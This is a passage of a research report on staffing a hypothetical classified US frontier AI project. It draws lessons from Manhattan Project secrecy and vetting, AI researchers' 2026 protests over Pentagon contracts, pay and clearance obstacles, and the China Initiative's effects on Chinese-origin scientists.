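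Limits on sharing information between Los Alamos and the other sites remained, and they caused delays. In the summer of 1943, the laboratory's governing board complained that it couldn't schedule its work because it received vague and contradictory estimates of when bomb material would arrive. Oppenheimer didn't get permission to visit the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until November. Edward Condon, a physicist who had come from Westinghouse to help run Los Alamos, left after about a month and blamed the secrecy.

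Szilard later told Congress that compartmentalization had delayed the uranium bomb by 18 months, while Groves thought it had made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Both claims are hard to test. The scheduling trouble is firmer evidence because the laboratory's official history records it.

An AI project could follow the example of Los Alamos and put the people who work on training data and those who work on algorithms on one isolated site, where they could talk to each other. But researchers would have to accept the isolation, and a single spy could learn much more than if the groups were separated. At least two people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

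### The British Mission and Klaus Fuchs

In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to work more closely on the bomb, and British scientists began arriving at Los Alamos that December. About 20 worked there, in nearly every division. Three led research groups, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Groves accepted Britain's assurance that all the scientists it sent had passed British vetting, and the Army never asked the FBI to investigate them. One was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled the Nazis and become a British citizen. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes how Britain cleared him despite concerns at MI5, its domestic security service, after his superior Rudolf Peierls vouched for him. Fuchs gave the Soviets much of what he learned about the bomb's design. He confessed in 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years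 in prison.

Because American officials accepted British vetting, they apparently never weighed MI5's doubts about Fuchs themselves. They might well have cleared him anyway, since they cleared Oppenheimer with far more against him. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. The Army's own vetting missed David Greenglass, an American sergeant at Los Alamos who also passed secrets to the Soviets. In 1944 the project's internal history wrongly credited its agents with preventing any substantial loss to spies, as a Federation of American Scientists page, *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017), notes.

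Britain, Canada and the United States suspended their talks on atomic energy when the police arrested Fuchs, according to the British government historians' *What's the Context?* (2020). Britain then introduced more intrusive vetting, and MI5 tapped the phones of some of his colleagues. Aschenbrenner's proposed coalition of allies would raise the same question of whether to trust another country's vetting. The United States could accept its allies' clearances, or repeat their investigations and make foreign staff wait longer.

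### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came with the British, is the best-known person to leave the project on principle. He had refused to take British or American citizenship, and Groves made an exception to admit him. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he asked to leave when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their effort.

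*Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, describes what happened next. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could show that the conversations in the file were invented. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and a box holding his research notes and letters disappeared on the way. The United States refused to let him back in until 1964, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Joseph Rotblat*.

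Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks Rotblat was partly pushed out. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) relays Brown's argument that Britain wanted to remove non-British scientists from its team to calm a dispute with Groves over French researchers. Rotblat acknowledged that he had left personal matters out of his story. Both explanations could be true, but if British officials wanted him gone, we can't infer from his case how easily a scientist whom Groves needed could have resigned.

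Rotblat also tried to explain why so few scientists left as he did. He thought most had no moral doubts about the work. Among those who did, he wrote, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would end the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. These are his recollections from about 40 years later, not survey results.

### When the emergency ended

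Many of the scientists at Los Alamos were on leave from universities and could go back when the war ended. Oppenheimer, Bethe and Fermi all left. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over from the Army in January 1947, and the law that created it required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of everyone with access to nuclear secrets.

In November 1946 Groves wrote to David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, that he saw no reason why people with damaging information in their files "cannot be eliminated". Lilienthal replied that Groves could not have thought them very dangerous, since he had kept many of them on well after Hiroshima. British security officials also re-examined scientists they had cleared only because winning the war came first.

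Oppenheimer remained one of the government's most influential scientific advisers until December 1953, when the AEC suspended his clearance. Much of the case against him concerned the Communist associations that Groves had known of ten years earlier, but it also included his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the AEC's legal standard. The physicist Edward Teller said it would be wiser not to clear him, and many colleagues shunned Teller for saying so, as the encyclopedia article *Oppenheimer security hearing* recounts. In June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one against restoring the clearance.

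The hearing clearly angered scientists, but it is much less certain how many it put off secret work. There is no good count of people who turned down jobs because of it, and the weapons laboratories kept operating. An AI researcher would face a similar risk. An administration in a hurry might overlook her foreign ties or political views, and a later one could remove her because of them.

### Does the comparison hold in 2026?

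Most of the conditions that helped Groves recruit and keep scientists are missing for AI. The United States was in a declared war, which made it easier for scientists to accept censorship and isolation as temporary sacrifices. The war also gave the government powers over people it distrusted. When investigators identified suspected spies at a Berkeley laboratory, the laboratory dismissed them and the Army drafted some into posts where it could watch them. Congress has not declared war since 1942, and the draft ended in 1973. Some AI researchers may consider competition with China just as urgent, but the government has no comparable power over those who don't.

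The Manhattan Project also had no commercial rival in building atomic bombs, though it competed for scientists with other war work. Los Alamos could therefore set many salaries on a "no loss no gain" principle, paying academics at their previous monthly rate for 12 months instead of the usual ten. Matching a frontier researcher's pay and company shares would cost far more. A project that left researchers on company payrolls would avoid much of this problem, though they could still resign and join another firm.

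The émigrés of the 1940s had mostly fled the governments that the United States was fighting, so few people thought that Fermi would help Mussolini. Many Chinese researchers at American labs instead came to study or work, and may still visit parents in China. Some oppose the Chinese government, but hostility to one government is an unreliable guide to a person's other loyalties. Fuchs, who had good reason to hate the Nazis, spied for the Soviet Union.

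Groves also controlled the money. When the project needed at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who got the funds approved without telling most of their colleagues about the project. Private companies now pay for frontier AI and own most of its computers. The government can restrict what they do, as it did to Anthropic in June, but it can't end a rival project by declining to fund it.

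The Manhattan Project most closely resembles frontier AI in the small size of its field. Nine physicists attended the 1942 Berkeley conference that reviewed the theory of the bomb, and the first plan for Los Alamos assumed about 100 scientists. Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred is not much larger, though he estimated that thousands of people had access to the labs' secrets. In 1942 Bush could imagine bringing "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject under government control. An American AI project could not bring in researchers in London or Beijing the same way, and they already know enough to continue the work without it.

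## Would researchers agree to work in secret?

Many US citizens at frontier labs would probably accept secrecy, since they already work under a good deal of it. More would object to what the government might do with their work than to the secrecy. Pay would be a serious obstacle only if the project made them federal employees. No published survey appears to have asked frontier lab staff whether they would join a classified AI project, so the evidence comes from older surveys of other AI workers and from lab employees' reactions to military contracts in 2026.

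### What a researcher gives up

Frontier researchers already publish little, but they can still win public credit when a lab announces a result. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A classified project might have kept both the proof and the mathematician's name secret.

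Prepublication review would burden researchers more, because it lasts for life. The agreement people sign for access to SCI requires them to submit any writing, even fiction, that touches on the secrets or on the work that produced them. The agency has 30 working days to reply. A researcher who left for a university would have to submit any paper on training models that she had reason to think derived from her classified work, and a six-week wait could make her miss a conference deadline. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had skipped the review, even though the government did not argue that the book contained anything classified.

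People with security clearances must also report private trips abroad, and they usually need approval before they go. A researcher with parents in Shanghai would need a security office's approval for each visit to them.

A researcher who joined would also lose colleagues. A Top Secret project would exclude all noncitizens under current rules, and by the earlier estimate they make up 35 to 50 percent of a lab's US researchers. Some citizens who don't mind secrecy might refuse to join because the people they work best with couldn't join them.

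### Pay and shares

The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Agencies can pay some scarce experts more, but LawAI concluded that existing pay ceilings would probably make it impossible to pay hundreds of AI security specialists competitive salaries. By 2025, the labs' job ads for researchers in California commonly listed base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Someone with that award and a $400,000 salary would lose about 90 percent of their income by moving to a job at the top of the ordinary federal scale.

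The government could afford to match this. Paying 300 researchers $2 million each would cost $600 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the defense budget. But Congress would probably have to authorize salaries five times the president's.

A researcher who became a federal employee might have to sell her stake in the lab to comply with conflict-of-interest law. LawAI lists stock options, profit participation units and restricted stock among the holdings that could cause trouble. She would also normally forfeit any unvested shares. Selling is easier at a listed company, which Anthropic now is, than at a private one. Regular federal employees can defer the capital gains tax when they sell on ethics officials' instructions, but special government employees can't, and LawAI proposes that status for its reserve corps.

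LawAI also warns that restrictions on former officials could interfere with their work long after brief service. The strictest bars them for life from representing a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on as officials. A researcher could still go back to her lab, but she couldn't argue its side in a dispute over that contract.

Contractors' employees avoid nearly all of this. The company sets their pay, and they keep their shares. On contracts priced by cost, the government limits how much of each person's pay it will reimburse (about $670,000 in 2025). Agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers, and the company can pay the rest itself. The remaining risk is that their shares could lose value if classification stopped the company from selling its best models to the public.

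### Attitudes before 2026

The best-known protest by AI workers was against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in the program, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

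The most relevant survey came two years later, in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, a CSET study by Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020). They emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six US metropolitan areas, and only 160, or 4 percent, replied. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40 percent were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. In *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, CSET compared this with a second survey and reported that most tech professionals in both were willing to work on such projects.

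The 2020 sample matched the wider AI workforce in those cities by employer size and location, but it probably doesn't match frontier labs. Among respondents who gave their citizenship, 81 percent were American, compared with the 50 to 65 percent estimated earlier for the labs. People who dislike the Pentagon may also have been more or less likely to reply. Aiken and colleagues tested this by leaving national defense out of some invitations, which made no clear difference to the response rate.

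Each respondent also read about one of five invented contracts and said whether they would work on it. 86 percent were willing to work on a project to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, compared with 42 percent for a project to give US soldiers augmented reality headsets. Only 19 people saw the soldier version, so the true figure for it could be from about 20 to 65 percent, but the preference for humanitarian over battlefield projects was statistically significant.

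The drawback respondents chose most often was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use their work. Some chose clearance and classification requirements, but most of them felt positive about Pentagon projects. Only one of the 17 respondents who felt negative chose those requirements. These numbers are tiny, but security rules seem to mainly deter people who would otherwise take part.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

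Anthropic accepted secret work but objected to some uses of its model. Claude was the first commercial language model the government authorized for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. In early 2026 the company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". When the talks failed, the administration canceled Anthropic's government contracts and labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had previously applied only to foreign firms. Anthropic sued. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional in August, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November.

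Employees of Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic, urging their own companies in an open letter to refuse the same two uses. The letter had more than 450 signatures, about half of them named, when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, and nearly 900 by March 10. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

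OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours of the collapse. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman later apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

### Google's classified contract

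The Google protest that followed was specifically about classified work. In late April, as Google negotiated with the Pentagon, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse it. They argued that Google can't see how anyone uses its models on an isolated network, which leaves "trust us" as the only safeguard (The Next Web, *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*). They objected to being unable to see what the military did with their work, which is different from objecting to keeping secrets themselves.

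Google signed anyway. The contract allows "any lawful" government purpose. It says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits, according to legal experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, roughly a third of the Maven total. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' leverage and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organize. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues hadn't heard of the contract, so the number of signatures probably understates the opposition.

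At least four Google employees have quit publicly over the company's military work:

- Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, who explained his decision in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026)
- a Google director, whose June resignation Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*
- Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, who told the BBC in October that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and knew little about them (王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, gives a Chinese account of the interview)
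- Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, who also resigned in October over contracts with the US and Israeli militaries

Much of the organized opposition is in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters. Its UK staff voted in May to unionize. On November 12 two unions asked a government body to order a formal ballot covering about 1,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites WIRED. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Liguori as an Italian national living in London. A US project could not have given her a security clearance, and probably could not have cleared most of her British colleagues either. The loudest protests of 2026 may therefore be weak evidence about the views of the American citizens a classified project would need.

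### Signs that researchers would accept secrecy

Lab employees already accept broad limits on what they can say. Google's staff agree never to disparage the company, even after they leave, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. This goes further than prepublication review in one respect, because it covers criticism that reveals no secrets. Liguori, the whistleblower, broke the agreement by speaking out, and in November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticize Google after leaving. The government would be much less likely to waive its rules on classified information.

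Many AI workers also choose defense work, or at least tolerate it. Just over half of the people in the 2020 survey had worked for an organization with Pentagon contracts. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use AI on classified networks. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among them, and none is known to have lost a large part of its staff as a result.

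Concern about dangerous AI may make secrecy more acceptable. In late November Mills reported in Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Researchers who think a model should never be released have already accepted much of what a classified project would require.

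But the same report also suggests why researchers might refuse. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models, so they are unlikely to join a government program to build stronger ones. Others fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, and they might trust officials either more or less than their bosses. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A researcher who shares that view would want outside experts to examine the model, and classification would make that harder.

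### Four objections and their remedies

Researchers would often have more than one objection to joining a classified project. Someone might object to autonomous weapons and also need enough pay to cover a mortgage in San Francisco, so neither higher pay nor a promise about weapons would be enough alone.

| Objection | What might reduce it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | Free discussion inside the project, quick prepublication review, a date for declassification | Each makes leaks more likely |
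| Military use | Binding limits on use, and cleared lab staff who can check them | The government refuses to let companies set limits |
| This administration | Limits set by Congress and enforced by courts | Legislation is slow, and some researchers would not trust it |
| Loss of income | Contractor status or special pay rules | Company shares could still lose value |

The income objection is the easiest to meet, because the government can leave researchers on company payrolls. The objection to military use has been much harder to meet since June, when the White House issued its national security memorandum on AI. According to Breaking Defense, the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, with narrow waivers. This makes it harder for a lab to reassure its staff by promising limits on use.

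OpenAI had proposed a partial remedy in February. It wanted some of its researchers to hold security clearances so they could track how the military used its models and advise on the risks, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). This would address the Google employees' complaint that nobody at the company can see what happens on a classified network. Axios expected the Pentagon to resist the proposal as too much company influence over government work. Cleared researchers also couldn't tell their colleagues what they had seen, so the colleagues would have to trust them.

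Distrust of the current administration is a separate problem, because some researchers might accept the same terms from another president. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the June memorandum's policies. But in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Vinh Nguyen, he doubts that anyone will trust this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy, since it has acted as if executive power had no limits. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. That would help with researchers who worry about broken promises, but not with those who think the administration would ignore the law.

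Researchers who object to polygraphs are mostly objecting to one agency's hiring practices, and choosing another sponsor could satisfy them.

### What stated intentions can predict

People sign letters far more often than they resign. About 1,000 signed the Google letter, and four are known to have quit publicly, though the BBC found others who were preparing to leave. In the 2020 survey, few respondents said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer bid for a contract they disliked. Many more said they would avoid working on the project.

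Even when a researcher has signed a formal pledge, it is hard to predict when they will leave. In 2018 Jeff Dean signed a pledge that, in Turner's view, obliged him to leave if Google gave up control over military uses of its AI. Dean stayed when Google signed the Pentagon contract, and a researcher who had quit DeepMind over the deal criticized him for it in Transformer. By August Dean had left Google. Turner welcomed his departure as honoring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public evidence shows he left because of the contract.

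These resignation figures probably understate how many researchers would refuse to join a classified project. None of the protesters of 2026 had to apply for a clearance, give up a phone at the door or leave behind colleagues from abroad. They could oppose the contract and carry on with the same work, so staying was the easiest choice. Staying would still be fairly easy for a citizen if the cleared team were inside her company, because she would fill in a form and keep her desk, salary and shares. A national project in the desert would require her to leave her job for a new one, so even people who were only reluctant would tend to stay where they were.

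Surveys are better at showing which projects researchers prefer than at predicting how many would join one. The preference for humanitarian over battlefield work would probably hold at the labs, and so would the finding that clearance rules mostly bother people who are otherwise willing. It would therefore be easier to recruit for a project presented as defending American networks or containing dangerous models than for one presented as building weapons, if researchers believed the description.

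Events could also change researchers' minds quickly. In the 2020 survey, 40 percent of those who felt positive about Pentagon work said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9 percent of those who felt negative. A crisis with China would probably bring in more of those already inclined to join, but few of those who had signed the letters.

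## What did the China Initiative do to Chinese-origin scientists?

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage. Its best-known defendants were professors accused of failing to disclose Chinese jobs and funding on government forms. The program frightened many Chinese-origin scientists in the United States, and more of them left the country while it ran. It is much less certain that the program caused those departures. Most of the top Chinese-origin AI researchers stayed.

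### From spies to grant forms

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on November 1, 2018, according to the law firm Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022). He described universities and research institutions as targets alongside defense and intelligence agencies, according to Thorp's *The China Initiative must end* (2022). Officials worried about "non-traditional collectors", meaning engineers, academics and students who gather information for China alongside legitimate work, sometimes without realizing it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) quotes the FBI director saying in January 2022 that more than 2,000 investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal information and technology.

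Some cases fitted the program's stated purpose. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets, according to a copy of the Justice Department's case list kept by the USC US-China Institute. Courts also convicted Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who had been researchers at an Ohio children's hospital, of stealing trade secrets for China.

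In the university cases, by contrast, prosecutors treated failure to list a Chinese appointment as fraud or a false statement, which they could charge without showing that any secret had reached China. Agencies that fund research ask applicants to list their other jobs and grants so that they can spot conflicts of interest and avoid paying twice for the same work. The Wire China, drawing on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reported that the department had indicted about 20 US-based academics in three years and had formally accused only one of stealing secrets.

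Counts of the outcomes differ. The Wire China found that four of those academics had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. A tally reproduced in APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* listed 24 academics and government scientists, nine of whose cases had ended in acquittal or dismissal. Law360's *'Overheated'* also found more dismissals than convictions. The law professor Rowe, by contrast, writes that courts convicted almost all the professors she examined, though prosecutors charged none of them with economic espionage. The counts cover different people at different dates, and several cases were still open in late 2021. The Justice Department's own list is a poor basis for counting because the department removed dismissed cases from it around then without explanation.

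Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that the program had found very little, if any, evidence of trade secrets reaching China early. That is fair for the professors' cases but not for the whole program, since the hospital researchers did steal secrets.

### Three cases that collapsed

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, was a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee. In February 2020, prosecutors charged him with hiding a part-time post at a Beijing university while doing NASA-funded research. At his trial, an FBI agent admitted having wrongly told the University of Tennessee that Hu had links to the Chinese military. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him, finding no adequate evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA. He had lost his job by then, but the university later took him back.

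In January 2021, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a naturalised US citizen and mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The National Association of Scholars lists the charges as wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement in a tax return. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later prosecutors dropped all the charges, reportedly after Energy Department officials told them that the department's rules had not required him to disclose the ties in question. "I will never be the same Gang Chen again," he said, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump’s Troubled ‘China Initiative’ After Failures, Criticism* (2022).

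The department also charged several visiting Chinese researchers with hiding military ties on their visa applications, then dropped those cases in July 2021 without giving a reason. According to Law360, documents from the litigation showed that some people at the FBI had doubted whether the scientists had broken the law.

### Why the department stopped

Matthew Olsen, who took over the Justice Department's National Security Division in late 2021, reviewed the China Initiative and ended it on February 23, 2022. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said the department had intended the initiative as a coherent approach to the Chinese government's spying, hacking, theft of trade secrets and intimidation of dissidents. He defended the prosecutors' motives and said the threat was still growing. But he thought that grouping cases by country had created a "harmful perception"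 that the department applied a lower standard to China-related conduct, or viewed people with family ties to China differently. He also acknowledged that the grant cases could discourage scientists from research in the United States.

Olsen's division would now supervise the academic cases and weigh whether the researcher had acted deliberately, whether the omission mattered, and whether it was connected to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would be much less likely to face charges. However, he stood behind the pending cases (WFDD, 2022). One was against Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas. A jury convicted him that April, the judge set aside most of the verdict, and an appeals court overturned the rest in 2024.

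Republicans in Congress have tried repeatedly to revive the China Initiative. Asia Times quotes a senator who complained that the Biden administration had ended it while China committed at least 60 known acts of espionage. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report told the Justice Department to restore the program's policies (Samson, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, 2026). In a letter opposing the move, Chu and Hirono, two Democratic members, pointed out that Congress had rejected similar language in earlier years. Congress rejected it again in January 2026, after more than 1,000 academics had objected (Asian American Scholar Forum, *Community Victory*, 2026).

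A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 1468, would create a "CCP Initiative", named for the Chinese Communist Party, with a strategy for dealing with researchers in laboratories, universities and the defense industry who pass technology to China. The House Judiciary Committee issued its report on the bill on June 15, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 1468 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

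Investigators don't need a named program to open cases. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, told a panel in June that the country was in "an era of China Initiative 2.0". He described a large rise in investigations of scientists with links to China, some involving home searches or border stops, though most had not led to charges (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). In March, Danhao Wang, a Chinese semiconductor researcher at the University of Michigan, died shortly after federal officers questioned him. As a defense lawyer, Fisher sees only people in trouble, so his account can't show how common the investigations are.

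### What the faculty survey measured

The most cited evidence on how scientists reacted comes from Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in revised form in 2023. They helped the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that scientists founded after Chen's arrest, to survey Chinese-origin faculty at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They analyzed 1,304 responses:

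- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 42 percent were afraid of conducting research.
- 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.
- 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin faculty as a whole. The forum distributed the survey through its members and 11 Chinese-American professional associations, and people with a grievance were more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that this, along with respondents' wish to give the expected answer, would exaggerate the program's effect. Two earlier surveys gave similar results but could share the same bias.

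The survey is also weak evidence of cause. It was conducted only once, so its results can't be compared with 2017, and the pandemic had made life worse for Chinese Americans in other ways. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent of respondents cited government investigations and 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence. Fear of conducting research still predicted the wish to leave after Xie and colleagues adjusted for field, rank and experience of insults. That makes a link between the investigations and people's intentions more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on those intentions.

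The most useful finding for a classified AI project is why people wanted to avoid grants. Of the 445 who did, 84 percent feared legal liability if they made a mistake on a form, and about two thirds worried that their Chinese collaborations would bring them under suspicion.

### Did more scientists leave?

Xie and colleagues also counted departures by searching a database of scientific papers for authors with Chinese surnames who had first published from a US institution and later published only from institutions abroad. According to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the published results, *Reverse Brain Drain?*, the count rose from 900 people in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and departures increased by 75 percent after the program began. The share of those leaving who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from a little under half in 2010 to two thirds in 2021.

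The growth rates below are calculated from a table of moves to China only, by field, in the 2022 version of the paper.

| Field | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | Growth per year, 2010–2018 | Growth per year, 2018–2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | 12% | 15% |
| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 416 | 639 | 14% | 15% |
| Life science | 131 | 393 | 478 | 15% | 7% |
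| All fields, including social science | 370 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 14% | 12% |

On these figures, the number of scientists moving to China was already growing fast and kept growing at about the same percentage rate, though the annual increase rose from about 87 people to about 143. The published count of moves to all countries shows a much sharper change in trend. If its 75 percent rise runs from 2018 to 2021, departures grew by about 20 percent a year over that period, compared with 6 or 7 percent before. The size of the program's apparent effect therefore depends heavily on which series one uses.

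Neither series gives a departure rate. The number of Chinese-origin scientists in the country was growing, so departures would have risen even if each scientist had been no more likely to leave. The dates are also imprecise, because a move is recorded only when the scientist publishes from the new institution. Some people who appear to have left in 2019 must have decided to leave before the program began.

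China was meanwhile offering more money, prestige and capable colleagues every year. COVID-19 probably had opposing effects, since harassment gave people a reason to leave and closed borders kept them from going. One respondent wrote that only the pandemic and his or her US citizenship had stopped the family from leaving permanently.

### Lost work among those who stayed

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) is a better-designed study and covers scientists who mostly remained. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 percent of those cases concerned China. The study compared 35,140 US life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010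 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. If the investigations had an effect, the China group should have fallen behind the other group after 2018.

The group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2 percent relative to the comparison group, and citations to those papers fell by about 10 percent. Only a tiny fraction of the 35,140 scientists can have been under investigation, so most of the loss came from people nobody had accused. In 12 interviews, scientists described losing funding, losing students and collaborators from China, and avoiding new projects with Chinese institutions.

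This design gives better evidence of cause than a count of departures. The two groups had been on similar paths before 2018, and the gap started to close in 2019, before the pandemic. The losses were also larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese collaborators, which the pandemic alone wouldn't explain. Jia and colleagues say they could only partly account for COVID-19, because China's lockdowns hit people with Chinese collaborators hardest. They also can't separate the effects of the NIH investigations from those of the China Initiative, since the two began within months of each other. Their subjects were life scientists of all backgrounds, and fewer than a third of the China group had Asian family names.

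### The AI researchers who stayed

In December 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 researchers in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had a first degree from China and worked at US institutions. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked at companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising" in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. With only 100 people, the true share who went to China could plausibly be from 5 to 18 percent.

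This is compatible with the rise in departures, because thousands of people can leave while the great majority stay. Xie and colleagues say that the number returning is very small compared with the Chinese-American scientific workforce. In 2020 US universities awarded 5,730 science and engineering doctorates to students from China. If about 87 percent of them stayed, as in the previous decade, they added roughly 5,000 people, nearly twice the 2,621 who left in 2021.

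AI researchers also have more options than biologists. A biologist whose laboratory depends on federal grants has few alternatives if she stops applying for them. An AI researcher can move to a company that pays more and doesn't require grant applications, and many of the 87 did move from universities to companies. AI academics were affected too, though. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision center at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he was returning to China, and he went on to lead an AI institute at Peking University.

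Sheehan and Zhuang also followed people who had already come to the United States and succeeded. Their method misses students who stayed in China, who may account for most of the change. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, authors with Chinese first degrees rose from 29 percent of the sample to nearly half, while the share of all authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. The proportion of Chinese doctoral graduates still in the United States after five years has fallen from over 90 percent to about 83 percent, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. Students' plans have shifted more than stay rates. *Coming Home*, from the Institute for China-America Studies, cites a Migration Policy Institute survey in which Chinese science and engineering students split roughly evenly between staying and returning,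 though plans made in graduate school often change.

The 2019 group would also miss some newer departures. In a CNN tally, McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong counted at least 85 scientists who had left US jobs for Chinese institutions between the start of 2024 and late 2025, including more than half a dozen AI experts.

### Yang Zhilin and Qian Xuesen

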